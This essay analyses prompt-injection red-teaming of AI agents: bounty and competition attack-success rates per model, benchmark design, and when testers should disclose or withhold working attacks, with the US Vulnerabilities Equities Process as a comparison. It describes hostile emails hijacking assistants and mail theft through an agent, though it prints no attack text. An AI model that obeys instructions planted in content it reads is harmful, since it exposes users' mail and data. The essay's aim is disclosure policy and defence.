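Anthropic and Gray Swan ran such a bounty for a week before the release of Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Expert red-teamers competed for a prize pool in 11 new scenarios. Four scenarios involved tools, four involved coding, and three involved an agent operating a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which limited how often someone could score by making small changes to a template.

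Anthropic ran its own models without the additional protections in its products. The other companies' models were the versions customers get, which may include safeguards, so the set-up may have favoured those models. The last column is the number of attempts divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | About 530 |
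| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | About 530 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |
| Weakest model | 14.29% | 7 |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied overall but had different weaknesses. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.35% of the time in the tool scenarios and 0.1% in coding, while the rates for Opus 4.8 were zero and 0.41%. When the models operated a computer, attacks on each succeeded 0.07% of the time. A rate of 0.07% could be a single success in about 1,400 attempts, so differences this small may be luck.

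An organiser can learn more from a bounty by also recording effort and payouts. Suppose a participant makes 20 attempts an hour and wants to earn $50 an hour. The prize per success would have to be about $80 against a model that fails on 3.08% of attempts, and about $1,300 against one that fails on 0.19%. If the organiser offered $200 and nobody claimed it, the model might be robust, or skilled attackers might have found better-paid work.

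The number of attempts helps distinguish these cases. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand failures therefore suggest a rate below 0.3%, at least for people of similar skill. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of robustness without a count of attempts, because perhaps nobody tried.

The wait for the next success can show whether a repair helped. Suppose attackers succeeded once in 50 attempts before the repair, and the first success afterwards came on attempt 400. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of waiting that long would have been about 0.03%. But one success is not enough to estimate the new rate, which could be anywhere from one in about 16,000 to one in 110. The organiser should count attempts rather than days, since a quiet week may only mean that participants were busy.

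This calculation assumes that equally skilled attackers keep taking part. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the Arena's results, so a model could look safer in a bounty simply because those people didn't enter. The Arena's $40,000 in prizes came to less than five dollars per successful attack, which suggests that many participants weren't there mainly for the money. Payouts from such a competition are weak evidence of what an attack would cost a criminal.

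Anthropic published success rates for its bounty but not the prize for each success, the hours people spent or the time to the first success. A live bounty also requires a model that people can legally access. Anthropic left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it had withdrawn them after a US export control order. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when that model's results came out.

### Replacing old attacks through competitions

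A competition can also supply the next benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues announced a plan for quarterly rounds, and by the end of June Anthropic was using a benchmark labelled as coming from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a further competition. The bounty added another 11 scenarios.

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic says that Gray Swan runs competitions regularly, but part of this growth came from leaving targeted models out of the comparison, which made more of the existing attacks usable. The growth therefore doesn't prove that there was a new competition every quarter.

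Gray Swan's previous benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, shows why it needs replacements. Claude models had scored almost perfectly on it for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting it in July. On the newer benchmark, these were the results for Opus 5 and its competitors that month:

| Model | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
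| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 later did better than Opus 5 on the September version. Fable 5.2 was announced in November, too late to be included in that comparison.

It isn't clear how many of these attacks the developers had seen. Participants hadn't targeted the models in the table, but they had targeted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gray Swan shared attacks under the rule it used after the first Arena, Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on those that targeted Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say whether it received them or used them in training, so outsiders can't assume the 2.0% is a rate for entirely unseen attacks.

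Schneier concludes from the Opus 5 figures that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but he thinks it is impossible to prevent in general. The benchmark supports his claim about specific cases, because its attacks are specific texts that worked on other models, and nobody revised them after they failed on Opus 5.

Comparing one round with the next is difficult because the scenarios, the participants and the models all change. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when Gray Swan refreshed the benchmark. An organiser could include the same downloadable model in every round. If attackers did much better against it in a new round, the scenarios were probably easier or the attackers had improved.

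Safety rules can also make comparisons harder. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, and in some scenarios these route the request to Opus 4.8. The score then measures a combination of models, which is closer to what customers use but less informative about the new model itself.

### Why one test isn't enough

The same models can perform very differently on different tests. The table below compares their results without added safeguards. The automated attacks come from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. For the coding test, Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier models.

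| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Live bounty, per attempt | 0.19% | 0.19% | Not entered |
| Secret browser environments, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Automated attacks on coding agents, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 look equally robust on the competition benchmark and in the bounty, but in the browser test Opus 4.8 failed 34 times as often as Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 had the best benchmark result of the three but did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser test. The benchmark and the bounty covered tools, coding and computer use but had no separate browser scenarios, which may explain much of the difference. The benchmark score would have been a poor guide for choosing a browser agent, at least if its maker had switched off the safeguards.

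The methods also differ in cost and in what they tend to miss:

| Method | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Last measurement and hash | A few days' delay and the runs | Every later version of the product |
| Repair test | Little more than the runs | Attacks unlike the reported one |
| Secret environments | Building realistic environments and paying skilled attackers | Situations the environments leave out, and gradual tuning if the developer sees the scores |
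| Live bounty | Prizes, supervision and access to the model | Attackers who don't take part |
| Recurring competition | A new event every few months | Attacks adapted to models that weren't in it |

Someone with one newsletter can do the last measurement and the repair test, and could try a few new attacks in a private mailbox. Bounties and competitions need an organisation to run them. A large company can pay for all five methods, but it shouldn't be the only one choosing the environments and publishing the scores.

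## Deciding whether to report now, after a last measurement, or not at all

Because testers can go on measuring robustness after a report, keeping an attack secret needs a justification of its own. The best one rests on four claims:

1. An honest test of AI agents protects many of their future users.
2. Repairing this particular attack would protect few people.
3. No other available test would be as good.
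4. Nobody else will find the attack before the test is over.

If all four are true, not reporting the attack prevents more harm than it causes. But the person judging them usually wants to keep the attack, so each one deserves skepticism.

### What an honest test is worth

Suppose a company is choosing between two email assistants for 100,000 employees. One falls for 8% of unseen attacks and the other for 2%, but the company doesn't know which is which. If it chooses at random and each employee gets one hostile email in the following year, it can expect 5,000 hijackings. A test with 50 independent unseen attacks would identify the better assistant about 92% of the time, if a coin toss settles any ties. Using the test to choose would reduce expected hijackings to about 2,500. These figures are invented, but they show how a test could protect thousands of people.

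But this benefit comes from the whole set of attacks. With 49 attacks instead of 50, the company would choose correctly about 0.2 percentage points less often, leading to roughly 14 more hijackings. Under the earlier assumptions, with a 10% monthly rediscovery rate and a fix that stops half the exploitation, keeping the newsletter attack secret for six months would add about 2,900 hijackings, though only 58 of them would make someone miss an urgent message.

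A defender of secrecy can reply that each of the 50 attacks looks dispensable on its own, so a tester who follows this reasoning will report them one by one until none are left to test with. That seems right, and it is a good reason to decide about a large set as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who has only one newsletter.

### Whether a repair would protect anyone

A repair is least useful when the attack depends on a single wording, since attackers can find another. Some reports lead to no repair. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the AI assistant Grok was still leaking users' data in August, two months after a researcher's warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an October 2025 jailbreak report to Grok's developer that included evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon but got only an automated reply.

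But the holder usually can't tell what a developer could fix. If the developer does nothing, the holder can still set a deadline and warn users when it passes. If the attack stays secret, users get neither a fix nor a warning.

Some developers probably respond to a report by training on the attack's exact text and fixing nothing else, which spoils a test item without protecting anyone. This is the best argument against reporting, but losing one test item does less harm than leaving people's mailboxes open because the holder wrongly expected a useless repair.

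### Whether another test would do

Good attacks may be getting harder to replace. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested.

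Even so, people keep writing new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from Reflection AI, lists Arena competitions in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. When an upgraded Claude model resisted the old attacks in early tests, NIST staff organised an exercise to write new ones.

Keeping attacks secret makes it easier to compare this year's agents with last year's, and it spares a small university group the cost of a competition to collect new ones, which it can't afford. If the attacks do change, running the same downloadable model in every round helps with the comparison. The cost is harder to avoid, but a group too small to replace its attacks probably has too few of them for a good test.

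### Whether the secret will hold

RAND's collection of software flaws suggests that a flaw can stay secret for years, and four of the five widely working templates in the Arena each had only one known finder. But in July, different teams published four attacks within ten days, and Constantin traced all four to the same flaw. Someone who has found a way to exploit that flaw can expect others to find one soon.

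AI may also shorten the time a flaw stays secret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. Lbath and colleagues saw the increase in discoveries but no faster exploitation, so the evidence on criminals is mixed. Ofonagoro worries in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) that the same trend will use up the secret flaws that governments depend on for hacking.

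A tester may need only a few weeks of secrecy, though, and can promise to report the attack as soon as anyone else uses it. But the tester may never find out that someone has. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a way to steal email through ChatGPT, which they called ShadowLeak. In a report quoted by The Record, they wrote that the attack leaves no evidence at the network level and that a business customer would find it nearly impossible to detect. Secrecy may still be defensible if it is short, but the promise doesn't help justify it.

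### The people who bear the risk

Even if all four claims are true and secrecy reduces the total number of hijackings, the people whose mailboxes stay exposed haven't agreed to take the risk. Some of them may never use an agent chosen with the help of the test. Bargury makes a related point about risks that no developer can remove. Hiding them, he writes, "robs users of informed choice".

When a tester keeps an attack secret for measurement, users carry the risk for somebody else's benefit without being asked. One could object that nobody asks users about an ordinary embargo either, and that a tester couldn't ask without describing the attack. But during an embargo, the developer is supposed to be working on a repair for the exposed users.

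The holder can reduce the unfairness by publishing a warning without the attack text. For example, the holder could warn users that a hostile email can hijack this kind of assistant, so that they can disconnect their mailboxes. Warning users is not the same as getting their consent, though, and an employee whose company requires the assistant may not be able to disconnect their mailbox.

Whoever holds the attacks may also profit from keeping them secret. A researcher with unseen attacks can publish a harder benchmark, and a company has something to sell. Kahn reports that Gray Swan tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI also sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its latest contest. None of this proves that Gray Swan keeps attacks secret for the wrong reasons, but it justifies having someone else check.

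### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

Governments have been making this kind of choice for longer. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep it secret for spying, law enforcement or military operations. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009, but the public saw a redacted version only in 2016, after a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

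The current U.S. rules are in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). An agency that finds a flaw notifies a secretariat at the National Security Agency and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If talks don't settle a disagreement, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can vote. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result.

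The board has representatives from ten parts of the government:

- The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury.
- The Central Intelligence Agency.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
- The Office of Management and Budget.

They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor would fix it and customers would install the fix. They weigh these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence or military work and whether another method would work instead. They also consider the effect on companies and allies.

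The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. Once the government decides to disclose, it aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the flaw every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public, or some other measure removes the danger.

The government published these rules under pressure. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools, which led to demands for more openness (Dark Reading, 2017). Attackers then used the government's lost tools in large attacks in the US and abroad (The Washington Times, 2017). One of these attacks was WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. The NSA had kept the underlying flaw secret to use against foreign targets, a decision in which the hospitals' patients had no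 say.

Critics have also questioned the process itself. The Open Technology Institute, a policy group, welcomed the new charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) but called the process "highly secretive". Others objected that a non-disclosure agreement can keep a flaw out of the process, that the NSA has a privileged role, and that the rules don't require a risk rating. Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will uncover so many flaws that the process has to change.

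### Why a tester is in a different position

A government that keeps a flaw secret so it can attack an adversary needs the adversary to stay vulnerable. A tester only needs the developer not to have seen the attack before the test, and still learns something if the attack fails because the assistant has become more robust.

Testers can set an end date for keeping an attack secret more easily than an intelligence agency can. An agency can keep using a flaw for as long as it works, but testers learn most of what they can from an attack by running it on the current models. Testers can also replace an attack with another of similar difficulty, whereas a spy who needs access to one particular phone may have no substitute.

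Testers also have less authority than the VEP's board to impose the risk. The board answers to an elected government and includes departments that represent businesses and civilian networks, while someone who keeps an attack for a benchmark may have consulted nobody. A criminal can use an attack stolen from a tester just as well as one stolen from an intelligence agency, even though the tester's reasons for secrecy are more peaceful.

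A tester can adopt the VEP's presumption in favour of disclosure and its practice of letting people with different interests object. The VEP's annual review is too infrequent for testers, because developers may replace an agent's model several times a year.

### A rule for keeping an attack secret

By default, the holder should report the attack. If it works on a real product, the holder may first spend a few days on a last measurement, unless the attack can steal or destroy something valuable or criminals are already using it. Keeping it for longer is justified only if all of these conditions are met:

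- **Harm:** The attack works only in a simulation, or the worst it could do to a real user is trivial.
- **Repair:** A fix would prevent little exploitation, for instance because attackers could easily switch to another wording.
- **End date:** The holder has chosen a date for reporting the attack and won't extend it.
- **Storage:** Only a few named people can read the attack, and they keep it encrypted and out of ordinary email and shared folders.
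- **Review:** Someone with no stake in the benchmark has examined the case and agreed in writing.
- **Use by others:** The holder will report immediately if this attack or a close variant appears in the wild.

The first two conditions limit what users can lose, and the others guard against the holder's mistakes. The end date matters because expected harm grows faster than the waiting time, and because the holder may not notice that someone else has started using the attack. The storage condition is there because even the NSA lost control of its tools in the Shadow Brokers leak. A university group therefore shouldn't trust its own security too much.

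A suitable reviewer may be hard to find. CAISI and UK AISI have the Arena's full data, but both advised on its design, and employees of both co-authored the paper by Dziemian and colleagues. Anthropic proposed the competition, so it isn't a neutral judge either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would grade each report, notify every affected company and the relevant governments under a limited embargo, and publish figures on repair times. A similar body could review requests to keep injection attacks secret. Companies would pay for the clearinghouse's bounties, so it would need rules to keep them from influencing its decisions. Until such a body exists, a security researcher from another institution could review the requests.

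The newsletter attack doesn't qualify for longer secrecy, because it works on an assistant that people use and missing an urgent message can be serious. A short last measurement is easier to justify. Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals are already using the attack, and a repair would take a month and stop all exploitation. With the other assumptions as before, a three-day delay would add about 57 hijackings, of which about one would hide an urgent message. If the attack stole mail instead, the same delay would mean about 57 stolen inboxes.

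### A researcher who can steal mail

Radware's researchers were in this position with ShadowLeak, which targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers and analyses information. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) explains that attackers could have taken sensitive data from personal and company Gmail accounts connected to ChatGPT. As with the newsletter, the victim wouldn't see the instructions in the hostile email. Radware reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty, and OpenAI fixed it.

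A researcher with such an attack should report it immediately. The runs needed to prove the flaw are enough measurement, since every extra day risks more stolen mail. The attack fails the harm condition, and probably the repair condition too, because a developer can restrict where an agent sends data without recognising every hostile email.

The answer would change if the attack worked only on a laboratory copy of the assistant and the real product's defences blocked it every time. No current user would be exposed, so the researcher could finish a comparison before reporting the attack, or even keep it secret for a while if the other conditions were met. The researcher would have to keep testing the real product, though, because an update could remove the defence.

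An attack is still worth reporting when the developer is slow to fix it. Grok's users were still exposed two months after the report, which is a reason to warn them rather than to withhold the next report.

### A competition organiser with thousands of attacks

Most of the attacks from Gray Swan's first Arena can meet the harm condition. They worked on simulated agents with the companies' extra filters off, and a criminal would first have to find out details such as a particular email's ID number and the names of the agent's tools.

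An organiser in this position may keep most of the attacks until the next competition. This year's rounds are in April, June, July and August, so the wait could be only a month or two. The organiser should tell the reviewer the date in advance, then give each company every attack that works on its models, including those that participants wrote for a competitor's models.

If a technique works widely, training against it can protect many people, so the organiser should send each affected company an example straight away, without waiting for a last measurement, and keep only the other wordings secret. These will be weaker tests once companies have trained against the example, but they can still show whether the fix covers more than that example.

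The answer changes if the attacks work on the products people use. Gray Swan's latest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which began in October, comes close to that. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, participants attack "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Kahn adds that models in the public Arena now have their safeguards on. The attacks run in a closed test environment, so they don't harm anyone's mailbox during the contest, but a text that gets past the real software and safeguards may well work on a customer too. The organiser should therefore send each success to the affected companies as it comes in and rely on the next contest for new test items.

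### A government institute whose attack works on several models

Suppose a government institute finds a text that hijacks models from several companies. The attack has worked in test tasks, but the institute hasn't used it to steal anything through a real product, and there is no sign that criminals have it. The institute should spend a few days testing every model that might be affected, then report to all the companies on the same day and give them the same publication date.

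A last measurement on other companies' models helps users as well as testers, because it shows which companies need a warning. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks in a Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. An institute that tests only the model it started with could easily miss some of the companies whose users are at risk.

There isn't a good case for keeping the attack after that. A text that works on several companies' models probably exploits a weakness the models share, so fixing it could prevent a lot of harm. The institute can also write new attacks, as CAISI did for Claude.

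An institute that tests AI models has reason to report a working attack to foreign developers as well as domestic ones, because people in its own country may use the foreign models, and criminals can attack those users wherever the developer is based. The institute may still be tempted to warn only domestic companies, or to keep the attack secret, since attacks that no developer has seen are useful for comparing models. NIST describes one such comparison, in which CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login details.

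If the attack could take over a real product, or if criminals are already using it, the institute should skip the last measurement and report at once. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, where the attack could give a criminal control of a user's session. The institute can test other companies' models after sending the first report, and warn each company as soon as it has a result.
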